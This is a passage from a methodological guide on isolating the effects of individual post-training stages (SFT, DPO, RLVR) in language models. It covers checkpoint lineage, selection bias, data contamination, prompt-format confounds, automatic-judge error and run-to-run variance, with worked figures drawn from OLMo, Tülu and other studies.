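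Checkpoints from different training runs can also have nearly identical names. OpenEuroLLM, a European project for open language models, ran its own version of Ai2's SFT stage with the published settings. Its *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints* are in a repository whose name differs from Ai2's only in the organisation and the capitalisation of two letters. Subtracting the replica's score from that of Ai2's DPO checkpoint would mix two training runs.

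Version numbers matter as much. For the first OLMo 3 Think 32B, Ai2 stopped RLVR after 750 steps. It later continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1. On Ai2's safety tests, the DPO checkpoint scored 65.3, the first final model 68.8 and the later one 83.6. The stage difference for RLVR is 3.5 or 18.3 points, depending on which final model a researcher downloads. The files in a repository can also change while its name stays the same, so the record should include the commit identifier, which specifies one version of the files.

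### A table that pairs checkpoints by label

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studies the directions in which alignment moves a model's weights. For seven base models, it sorts public releases into columns for SFT, DPO and ORPO. The SFT and DPO columns show how far such labels can be trusted.

| Base model | Listed under SFT | Listed under DPO | Did the DPO model start from the listed SFT model? |
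|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 8B DPO | Yes |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B SFT | OLMo 2 7B DPO | Yes |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Zephyr 7B β | No, from Mistral 7B SFT β |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | A third-party upload | The names don't show it |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | A third-party upload | The names don't show it |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | A third-party upload | The names don't show it |
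| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | A third-party upload | The names don't show it |

The four Llama and Qwen models in the SFT column don't belong there, because "Instruct" is the name of the finished product. Meta followed SFT with preference training in its Llama 3 models, and Alibaba followed it with DPO and further reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5. Comparing either company's Instruct models with their base models therefore measures the effect of all the post-training stages together.

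How much does this damage the study? Its main result survives. For each weight change $\Delta W$, Ruscio and Thompson computed

$$\text{RSF}=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,\Pi\rVert_F^2\,/\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{k/d},$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the $k=50$ main directions of the layer's input, out of $d$ in total. A value of 1 is what a randomly oriented change would give, and 2 means twice that share. For the query and key matrices, which control where the model directs its attention, the value averaged 2.08 over 14 comparisons and exceeded 1 in all of them. Every comparison started from a base model and the claim concerns alignment in general, so it doesn't depend on which releases are SFT-only.

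In the Mistral row, the gap between 2.59 under SFT and 3.14 under DPO reflects different SFT datasets as well as DPO. Zephyr, the DPO model, was trained from the same base model as Mistral's Instruct model, not from the Instruct model itself.

Ruscio and Thompson isolated the DPO stage only for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two rows with a confirmed lineage. In OLMo 2, measuring from the base model hid the effect of DPO, because a base-to-DPO change consists mostly of what SFT did. Measured that way, the value was 1.71 after SFT and 1.70 after DPO, but the DPO update alone, measured from the SFT checkpoint, scored 2.67. In Tülu 3, the corresponding figures were 2.17, 2.18 and 2.08, so measuring from the base model would have done little harm there.

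### Comparing the weights

Ruscio and Thompson left two pairs out of their averages. In the matrices they studied, the DPO upload for Llama 3 8B barely differed from the base model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the DPO upload gave the same results as Alibaba's Instruct model to four decimal places. Very gentle training could explain this, and so could an uploading mistake, such as training a small add-on to the weights and never merging it. In either case, a behavioural test of the pair would show no effect of DPO, which a careless reader might mistake for a finding about DPO.

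The ratio above cannot catch such cases, because it ignores the size of a change and gives a value even for a negligible one. A plain relative distance, computed for each matrix, does catch them:

$$\delta=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{child}}-W_{\text{parent}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{parent}}\rVert_F}.$$

If $\delta$ is zero in every matrix, the two files hold the same model. If it is zero in only some matrices, training probably updated just part of the network.

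Distances between three checkpoints can also help to tell a chain from a pair of siblings. Suppose a developer trained $B$ from $A$ and then $C$ from $B$. If the two updates point in roughly unrelated directions, Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert W_C-W_A\rVert^2\approx\lVert W_C-W_B\rVert^2+\lVert W_B-W_A\rVert^2,$$

and the longest distance lies between the two ends of the chain. If $B$ and $C$ are both children of $A$, the longest distance lies between $B$ and $C$. Applied to the base model, Think-SFT and Instruct-SFT, this offers a check on Ai2's conflicting documents. It is supporting evidence only. Two runs on similar data may push the weights in similar directions, which breaks the approximation, and distances don't show which checkpoint came first.

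### Listing what changed

Once the parent is certain, the technical report usually supplies most of the remaining differences. For the step from Instruct-SFT to Instruct-DPO in OLMo 3 7B, Ettinger and colleagues give these:

| Component | What Ai2 did at the DPO stage |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Replaced SFT with DPO |
| Prompts | Used about 260,000, largely from the SFT pool, plus two sets that SFT had not used |
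| Answer pairs | Set Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B with thinking switched off, and added pairs ranked by a GPT model and synthetic multi-turn conversations |
| Length | Limited the gap between preferred and rejected answers to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn data |
| Settings | Tried several learning rates, dataset sizes and length limits |
| Selection | Took the best checkpoint for each length limit, then decided by informal tests and by score relative to length |

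Preference data tend to favour long answers, and models trained on them become wordier. Ai2 filtered its pairs to counter this (fourth row). If a researcher finds that Instruct-DPO is less wordy than other DPO models, the filter is the likely reason.

A stage can also differ between two sizes of the same model family. Before training the 32B Think model, Ai2 removed about 14,500 more examples from the SFT data, including answers in which the model gave itself another developer's name. Comparing how the two sizes describe themselves would therefore confound this change in the data with the effect of size.

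### How developers choose what to release

Lambert and colleagues started RLVR from their best DPO models and chose the final Tülu 3 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval. The published gains on those two tests may therefore be too high.

Suppose a developer measures several equally able candidates, each with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest score will exceed the candidates' true score by $0.56\sigma$ for two candidates, $1.03\sigma$ for four and $1.54\sigma$ for ten. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations, the standard deviation was about 0.88 points on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. With four candidates, the inflation would be 0.9 points on IFEval and 0.3 on MATH, small compared with most of the stage differences that developers publish.

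Retesting the released checkpoint removes this measurement error, but it doesn't correct for luck in training. Some runs of a recipe produce better models than others, and a developer who picks the best one releases a model that really is better than the recipe usually produces. Even an accurate score for that model therefore overstates the recipe's usual result.

Selecting the parent checkpoint for its score has the opposite effect. If $b_k$ is the inflation in the score of checkpoint $k$, the stage difference is off by $b_k-b_{k-1}$. If the developer chose a DPO checkpoint for its high IFEval score, the following RLVR stage looks less useful on IFEval than it was.

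The best remedy is to compare checkpoints on a test that played no part in selecting them. Ai2 used IFEval while developing OLMo 3 and kept IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, as an unseen check. In the 7B Think model, RLVR raised IFEval by 12.3 points and IFBench by 13.3. Since the gain was just as large on IFBench, choosing checkpoints by IFEval cannot be the main reason for it.

No such check exists for qualities that developers judge by eye. For OLMo 3 Instruct, Ai2 ran RLVR on two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in informal "vibe tests". It then chose the final model by average score, answer length and another vibe test. Differences in tone or brevity between the last two checkpoints may therefore reflect the taste of the people who chose them. Because two candidates went through RLVR, researchers also have to confirm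 which one became the parent of the final model, and whether it is the DPO checkpoint that Ai2 released.

### Training data that overlap with the stage or the test

Ai2 included instructions and worked reasoning in OLMo 3's mid-training, the training on curated data that follows the main pretraining run. The difference between the base model and Think-SFT therefore shows only what SFT added to a model that had already seen such data. A small difference may mean that the behaviour was already present before SFT. This seems to have been the case in the study of fabricated citations, where the Qwen2.5-72B base model behaved like post-trained models.

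OLMo 3 allows a direct check because Ai2 released the checkpoints from the end of each base-training stage. A researcher can test the checkpoint from before mid-training to see whether the behaviour appeared during mid-training or SFT. With most other families, the best option is to read what the developer disclosed about the base model's data and treat the difference between the base and SFT models with some caution.

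A separate problem is that SFT data may contain a benchmark's questions, which will raise the score at SFT whether or not the model has become more capable. Karouzos and colleagues looked for 13-token sequences shared by OLMo 3's post-training data and their 15 test sets. Nine sets overlapped by 2% or less. The other six, including HumanEval, IFEval and two parts of MATH, overlapped by 7 to 30%.

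Ai2 had filtered its data against its own test suite, but the filter's limits help explain these figures. It removed a match only if at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences also occurred in a training example, and it ignored generic phrases and strings of mathematical symbols. It also covered only the tests that Ai2 used, and two of the six, CRUXEval and WildBench, were not in Ai2's post-training suite.

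Karouzos and colleagues flagged the six sets but kept them, and found the same patterns there as on the other nine. That is reassuring for a study of how varied the answers are, but if the study measures accuracy, it would be safer to base the conclusion on the tests without overlap.

Contamination in the base model can also distort results from the RLVR stage. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which rewards unrelated to correctness improved benchmark scores as much as real rewards did, possibly because the mid-training data contained the test items. For the RL-Zero models, they therefore removed prompts that overlapped with pretraining or mid-training data. This makes the effects of RLVR easier to isolate in RL-Zero than in a model family whose base data are secret.

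### Which pairs isolate a stage

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), a study of advice-giving, includes checkpoint pairs that differ in how informative they are. It examines goal displacement, in which a model offers reassurance instead of the help the user asked for. For example, someone who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first may be told that they are not alone but hear nothing about unemployment benefits.

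Their test has 230 scenarios. A rater ignores every purely supportive sentence in an answer and judges whether a useful reply remains. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored the answers for the comparison of training stages. The table shows the share of displaced answers in the 65 scenarios where a distressed user also faces a hard practical constraint.

| Pair | Displaced answers | What separates the two checkpoints |
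|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 52.3% → 52.3% | The SFT stage |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 52.3% → 13.8% | The DPO stage |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to Instruct | 46.2% → 12.3% | All of Alibaba's post-training |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.2 to v0.3 | 29.2% → 12.3% | Whatever Mistral changed between two finished releases |

Only the OLMo 2 pairs isolate a single stage. The Qwen pair shows that post-training reduced displacement in another family, but the whole drop could have come at SFT. The Mistral pair is a lineage only if Mistral trained the newer release from the older one. Ariel and Laban acknowledge that it compares two post-trained models, and say this is because Mistral 7B has no base checkpoint. But the v0.1 base model is public, and Zephyr was trained from it. That base model would still be the wrong parent for v0.3 unless Mistral's documentation showed otherwise.

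So the evidence that displacement falls at DPO comes from a single lineage, and part of the measured drop may reflect more coherent answers. The test includes 65 control scenarios with neither distress nor a constraint, where displacement should hardly occur. OLMo 2 failed nine of them (14%) after SFT and none after DPO. Ariel and Laban attribute those failures to incoherent answers from the earlier checkpoints. If incoherence caused failures at the same rate in the scenarios with distress, about 25 points of the 38.5-point drop would reflect a change in how the model handles distressed users.

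The authors also scored 25 answers from each checkpoint themselves. They found eight displaced answers after SFT and one after DPO, the same direction of change that the automatic judges found. Ai2 also released the RLVR checkpoint, but the study stops at DPO, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasted into the finished model.

Even a correctly matched pair of checkpoints can give a misleading number if the test requires a kind of answer that the base model has not yet learned to give. In the 35 scenarios where the user wants only sympathy, OLMo 2's failure rate fell from 91.4% in the base model to 31.4% after SFT. Ariel and Laban attribute this to the base model's tendency to continue the text instead of replying to it.

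## Testing every stage under comparable conditions

When a base model continues a prompt instead of answering it, the cause is often the prompt's format. Developers train chat models on conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. After SFT, a question in this layout resembles thousands of training examples in which an answer came next. The base model's training data may not have included the markers at all. The prompt therefore tests both whether the base model answers and how well it does so, whereas the SFT checkpoint will almost always answer.

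Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same five sets of mathematics problems in four formats.

| Format | Average score |
|---|---|
| R1 template, which asks for reasoning and answer between tags | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 38.2 |

If a later checkpoint scored 40, its gain would be 40 points measured against the first row and under 2 measured against the last. No format suited every model, because the Llama and DeepSeek base models in the study answered questions more often with a template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time without one. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models on questions joined directly to their answers.

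### Separating the weights from the format

Suppose a researcher asks a base model and its SFT checkpoint the same 100 questions, once as plain text ending in "Answer:" and once in the chat template.

| Weights | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 correct, 90 answered | 30 correct, 52 answered |
| SFT | 56 correct, 94 answered | 62 correct, 99 answered |

Someone who tests each checkpoint in its usual format compares 50 with 62 and reports a gain of 12 points. Writing $S(w,f)$ for the score of weights $w$ in format $f$, that gain splits into

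$$\underbrace{S(\text{SFT},\text{plain})-S(\text{base},\text{plain})}_{6}+\underbrace{S(\text{SFT},\text{chat})-S(\text{SFT},\text{plain})}_{6}.$$

The score rises by 12 points from the base model on plain prompts to the SFT model in the chat template, but half of that apparent stage effect comes from the format. On plain prompts, SFT adds 6 points, and switching the SFT model to the chat template adds the other 6. If the format changes first, the chat template lowers the base model's score by 20 points and SFT then raises it by 32. Both calculations are correct because the effect of SFT depends on the prompt format.

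Most of the gap between 6 and 32 comes from how many questions each checkpoint answered. Among the questions it answered, the base model was right 56% of the time with the plain prompt and 58% with the template, compared with 60% and 63% for the SFT checkpoint. SFT therefore adds 4 points with the plain prompt and 5 with the template, and the rest of the 32-point gain comes from answering more questions. These percentages can overstate the accuracy of a checkpoint that skips hard questions, so it helps to compare both checkpoints on the 52 questions that the base model answered in the template.

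Published studies often fill in only three of the four cells because they don't run the base model in the chat template, but three are enough for the first split. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of places such as lakes. The Gemma 3 27B base model got 88% right when completing an unfinished sentence. The instruction-tuned version got 59% in its chat format and 58% with the same kind of unfinished sentence, so the format accounts for almost none of the 29-point drop. The exact size of the drop is less certain because Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they scored. The drop also reflects all of Google's post-training combined.

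In Laubrock's study of telling human from AI-written German texts, the format matters more. The measure is

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Zero is guessing, and a negative value means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

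| Model and texts | Base, plain | Final, plain | Final, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, textbook summaries | 1.64 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B, short chat messages | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

For Gemma, 0.96 of the total drop of 1.37 remains when both models get the same prompt. For OLMo 2, the final model improved by 0.35 on the plain prompt, but testing each model in its usual format would have hidden most of that gain, showing only 0.10.

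Laubrock's main result comes from giving each final model and its base the same plain prompt. The final model did worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change over six model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. To check whether the result depended on the prompt's wording, Laubrock repeated the test with a paraphrase and with the question placed before the text. The average decline persisted, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts.

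### When the answers change and the information stays

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma model forgot facts. They have good evidence that correct answers became rarer. When they sampled 8 to 12 answers per question, the base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of the questions, and the tuned model did so for 69%. But they looked only at what the models wrote, and a model can hold information that its answers don't use.

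Laubrock tested for this with probes. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives $d'$ for distinguishing true statements from false ones, and the highest value possible on this test is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, SFT | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
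| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probe separated true from false statements perfectly in Apertus before SFT, so the model already had the information, and SFT changed how its answers used it. The answers alone would suggest that SFT added the ability. OLMo 2's authorship judgments got worse at SFT, falling from −0.12 to −0.50 on the textbook summaries, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well in the final model.

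A probe can show that information is available, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore also copied internal states from one checkpoint into another. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT checkpoint's states for the words of the negated statement into the base model, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. So SFT had changed how this model encodes the statement, as well as how it produces the answer.

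Sometimes the probe's score falls too. When OLMo 3 Think judged ordinary factual statements, the score for its answers fell from 1.61 in the base model to 1.34 in the final one, and the probe's score fell from 1.89 to 1.64. Some of the information may therefore have become harder to reach. Without the probe, this case would look much like the authorship judgments.

### Two ways to prompt a base model

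Researchers who want a base model to answer questions usually put a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting). Besides showing the task, these examples influence how the model answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the similarity of models' answers to open-ended questions. They prompted two base models with two versions of the same three examples. The "form" version kept the examples' formatting, such as lists and bold type, and the "pure" version removed it and kept only the content.

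A language model then discarded refusals and answers that did not address the question, ended abruptly, repeated junk, or contained leaked reasoning or other stray text.

| Base model | Discarded, formatting kept | Discarded, formatting stripped |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the base of Tülu 3) | 9.0% | 17.7% |

Both columns used the same weights and example content, so removing the formatting is what made the base models look much less capable of giving a usable answer. For most post-trained models, the filter discarded under 4%, so anyone who tested only the "pure" version would have credited SFT with the whole improvement.

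Keeping the formatting also has a drawback. If the examples contain lists and bold type, the base model will tend to produce them, so a count of lists will partly measure the effect of the examples. The "form" version seems better for studying what the answers say, and the "pure" version for studying how they look, but important results should hold with both.

Qiu and colleagues treat the base models as a reference and draw conclusions about stages only from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, which they ran with identical settings. They are also right to leave the base models out of these conclusions because they used OLMo 3's Instruct branch, which starts from Think-SFT.

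OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers became closer in meaning over the training stages, with the average distance between their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the two models came to differ more in whether they used headings, stock openings and closing offers of help. Answers can therefore become more similar in content while becoming less similar in presentation, which embeddings capture only weakly. In a test with human raters, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with judgments of shared meaning and at only 0.14 with judgments of shared form. Both lineages come from Ai2, so part of the convergence may reflect similar preference data.

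Training is a more drastic way to familiarise a checkpoint with a test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained every model with reinforcement learning before scoring it. They trained it first on one solved problem and then on the test questions, for which the target was the majority answer. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led their base model by 27 points on average. After the extra training, the lead almost disappeared, except for versions that had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers.

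Wang and Heckel infer that much of the published gain came from familiarity with the task. However, their adaptation is a short reinforcement-learning run, so the base model may have caught up by learning what the other models had learned earlier. The method also suits only tests of ability, because adapting a model to a test of refusal or honesty would change the behaviour being measured.

### Settings that can imitate a stage effect

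| Setting | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The base model extends the question or writes the user's next turn | Run both checkpoints in both formats |
| Few-shot examples | Answers copy the examples' layout or their last label | Use the same examples at every stage, then change them |
| System prompt | Checkpoints ship with different defaults | Fix one text, then repeat with the defaults |
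| Temperature | Repeated answers are nearly identical at one stage and incoherent at another | Try several temperatures, the same ones at every stage |
| Token limit | Answers break off more often at one stage | Raise the limit until few break off at any stage |
| Reasoning traces | The scorer reads one checkpoint's reasoning, or removal leaves nothing | Extract final answers with one program and count its failures |
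| Refusals and empty answers | The number of scored answers differs by stage | Report them as separate outcomes |
| Answer length | Scores rise and fall with length | Report length, and compare answers of similar length |
| Automatic judge | The judge disagrees with people more at one stage | Check it by hand at every stage |

Examples can change a model's behaviour as well as its output format. With 16 labelled examples, the authorship judgments on short chat messages improved reliably in 8 of Laubrock's 11 model conditions. Examples also take up context, and sixteen textbook summaries did not fit into OLMo 2's window of 4,096 tokens. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) supplies examples to its chat-format tests as earlier turns of the conversation, which keeps them in the layout the checkpoint was trained on. The system prompt needs the same care, since different defaults were enough to create an apparent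 stage effect on answer variety in OLMo 3 Think.

Two checkpoints sampled at the same temperature can differ in how random their answers are. Temperature rescales a model's log-probabilities before sampling, and post-training often spreads these further apart. In Laubrock's data, the standard deviation of the log-odds between the two answers, across texts of the same class, was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. At temperature 1, a post-trained model will therefore tend to repeat one answer where its base model gives both. Depending on the research question, this difference may be a confound or the effect being measured.

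Using a different sampling method for each checkpoint is harder to defend. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning lowered Llama 3 70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 32.7% when the prompt contained no examples. But for the base models, the study used a decoding method that explores alternative openings to the answer, while for the tuned models it used ordinary repeated sampling. Some of the drop may come from this difference in decoding.

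A reasoning model can use all its tokens before it reaches an answer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model before and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, with reasoning switched on and a limit of about 16,000 tokens both times. First-attempt accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Answers also became 25% shorter, and the share that hit the limit fell from 9.6% to 1.6%. That 8-point drop could in principle account for the whole gain in accuracy. Repeating both tests with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

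In the same study, the gain in problems solved at least once over many attempts looked much larger when only the starting model was tested with reasoning off than in the matched comparison. Researchers sometimes have good reason to suppress reasoning. Tests of OLMo 3 Think's answer variety did so, and Laubrock inserted an empty reasoning block so that the next word would be the answer. The results then describe the model with reasoning suppressed, which may not be the mode its developer trained it for.

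Refusals and empty answers need their own columns because dropping them changes the sample. Qiu and colleagues kept a question only if every checkpoint had at least 30 usable answers to it, which reduced 300 questions to 263. This makes the comparison even, but it probably removes questions that were hard for the base models. Their filter also discards refusals, which is reasonable when measuring similarity but would invalidate a study of refusal. Counting only bad outcomes is also misleading, because a base model that rarely cites anything will produce few fabricated citations.

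Longer answers have more room for mistakes, hedges and lists. Qiu and colleagues count list items and bold passages per 100 words, which removes the simplest effect of length. These rates can still depend on length, since a greeting takes up a larger share of a short answer.

The automatic judge can produce a stage effect by itself. Suppose a judge detects a fraction $s$ of the answers that show some behaviour and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is

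$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

In a hypothetical example, 30% of answers are evasive both before and after DPO, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The judge catches 90% of the evasive answers from the SFT checkpoint but only 70% of those from the DPO checkpoint, because the DPO checkpoint's evasions are more polished. The measured rates are therefore 30.5% and 24.5%, so evasiveness appears to fall by six points when it hasn't changed. If the researcher knows the share of evasive answers the judge catches ($s$) and the share of other answers it wrongly flags ($f$) at each stage, they can recover the true rate from the measured rate $m$ as $p=(m-f)/(s-f)$. A single accuracy figure for the judge, pooled over all stages, would hide this difference between stages.

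Automatic measures that don't use a judge can fail in the same way. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), perplexity (how improbable a model finds a given text) agreed well with a separate benchmark of economics knowledge for six base models but was unreliable for their chat versions.

### A minimum protocol

1. Run every checkpoint with one set of prompts, examples, system prompt, sampling settings, token limit and scorer. Publish these test by test, as *Ambient LLMs* does for its eight tasks.
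2. Run every checkpoint again with the settings its developer recommends, usually on the model card.
3. Repeat the matched run with at least one other wording. If the test offers fixed options, use both orders. On the short chat messages, OLMo 2's base model chose "AI" for 89% of the texts with one order and for none with the other.
4. Report compliance for each checkpoint and format: the shares of answers that were usable, refused, empty, off the subject or cut short. Set a minimum before looking at the scores. Laubrock left a condition out of the statistical tests if the model gave the two permitted answers less than 30% of its probability.
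5. Label a random sample of answers from each stage by hand, without knowing the stage, and report $s$ and $f$ separately. A hundred answers may be too few, because at a true rate of 30% only about 30 of them show the behaviour. If $s$ is 90%, its standard error is then about 5.5 points.

The second run roughly doubles the cost of testing, but testing still costs much less than training. Hand-labelling is the most expensive part, and researchers who can't afford it at every stage could reasonably test fewer behaviours.

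### Matched or recommended settings

When two checkpoints are run with the same settings, only the weights differ, so matched settings are the natural choice for measuring what a stage did. But the same prompt text may suit one checkpoint better than the other. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers from models' outputs whether one descends from another, argues that omitting the chat template is fairer when some of the models are base models. Omitting it raised the method's accuracy by 1 to 3%. This is a sound reason to omit the template when tracing ancestry, but it doesn't show that a chat model will behave the same way for its users as it does with a plain prompt.

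An audit of a released model should start with the recommended settings, because people are likely to use the checkpoint that way. These settings don't always produce the best results. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the chat template lowered accuracy on mathematics questions in all six models it tested, with the content of the prompt held fixed. A related approach adapts the task to each kind of model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) asks tuned models a direct question and gives base models a statement to complete. This tests each model in a format that suits it, but any difference between the models may then come partly from the format.

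Testing with both plain prompts and the chat template is the best option when the results agree. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used both formats to compare how well the preferences of base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models between answers matched a reference ranking. The tuned model matched the ranking better than its base at every size and in both formats, but the template made the margins of two tuned models much larger. This is good evidence that instruction tuning improves the match, though the size of the improvement depends on the format.

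From SFT onwards the conflict is usually mild, because the checkpoints in a branch tend to share a template, and the matched run can be used for the main result. The step from base to SFT has no neutral format, so reporting the range of results across formats is more honest than reporting a single stage difference. If the two runs show effects in opposite directions, the researcher should report both rather than treat either as the effect of the stage, and should find out which setting reverses the direction, starting with the compliance rates.

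## Estimating uncertainty when each stage was trained once

Suppose an SFT checkpoint scores 60 on a test and its DPO successor scores 56, under both matched and recommended settings. Repeating the comparison could still give a different gap for three reasons. The models might sample different answers to the same questions, the researcher might choose different questions, and the developer might get a different model by rerunning DPO with a new random seed.

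### Three sources of error

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two and calls them prediction noise and data noise. For two checkpoints that each answer the same $N$ questions $K$ times, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{test}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2+\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2/K}{N}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is how much the true gap varies from question to question, and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is how much the gap measured from one pair of sampled answers varies around that question's true gap. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

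Answer noise can be large on small or hard tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when Ai2 tested the same models three times, the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.16 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't necessarily reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise was answer noise at temperature 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

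The training run does not appear in the formula, because every answer comes from the same two sets of weights. For a claim about a recipe, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2+\text{SD}_{\text{run}}^2},$$

where $\text{SD}_{\text{run}}$ is the run-to-run standard deviation. With 1.5 points of test error and 3 points of run-to-run spread, it comes to about 3.4 points. The table shows what more testing would achieve if $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ were 30 points, $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ 50 and $\text{SD}_{\text{run}}$ 3.

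| Test | Error for these two checkpoints | Error for the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 answer each | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 500 questions, 10 answers each | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 questions, 10 answers each | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The last row uses a hundred times as many answers as the first, but the error for the recipe is only a quarter lower. Training the stage three times and testing each result as in the second row would reduce that error to about 2.3, because averaging over $m$ runs divides $\text{SD}_{\text{run}}^2$ by $m$.

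A claim about one released checkpoint needs only the first term. An auditor who reports that a particular DPO checkpoint refuses more often than its parent is comparing two fixed files, so the results other seeds would have given don't affect the claim. The second term, for run-to-run variation, is needed when the auditor claims that the DPO recipe makes this SFT model refuse more. If the claim is that one recipe beats another, and the developer trained each once from the same parent, the run-to-run term counts twice, which raises the 3.4 points in the example to 4.5.

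### How much repeated runs differ

Model cards rarely report how much results vary between training runs. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, read the cards of 198 fine-tuned language models drawn at random from the more popular ones on Hugging Face. Three cards reported results from more than one run. More than half listed the random seed, usually 42, the default in the training software.

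Some teams have measured the spread across their own training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one SFT configuration of a Qwen model with three seeds, keeping the data, settings and 1,000-question test the same.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
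| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was wider than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They estimate the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe training variance as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the 4.4-point standard deviation across seeds is about two and a half times that.

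Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the 95% interval here runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Still, even the bottom of the interval is above the sampling error. To find out how many runs per recipe would detect a true difference $\Delta$ nine times in ten, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\text{SD}_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither.

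The spread between runs depends on what the test measures. In all three runs, the models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A single run of this recipe is therefore decent evidence about the language of the reasoning but poor evidence about accuracy.

Other teams report much less variation. Lambert and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT stage with five seeds at 8B and three at 70B. *PRIOR* (2026) repeats a reinforcement-learning stage three times from each of two SFT models that answer questions about images. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) repeats a method that trains a model on its own majority answers.

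| Repeated stage | Runs | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 5 | 0.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 3 | 1.3 |
| Greek reasoning, SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| *PRIOR*, reinforcement learning from the first SFT model | 3 | 0.2 |
| *PRIOR*, reinforcement learning from the second SFT model | 3 | 1.1 |
| Self-distillation | 3 | 0.3 |

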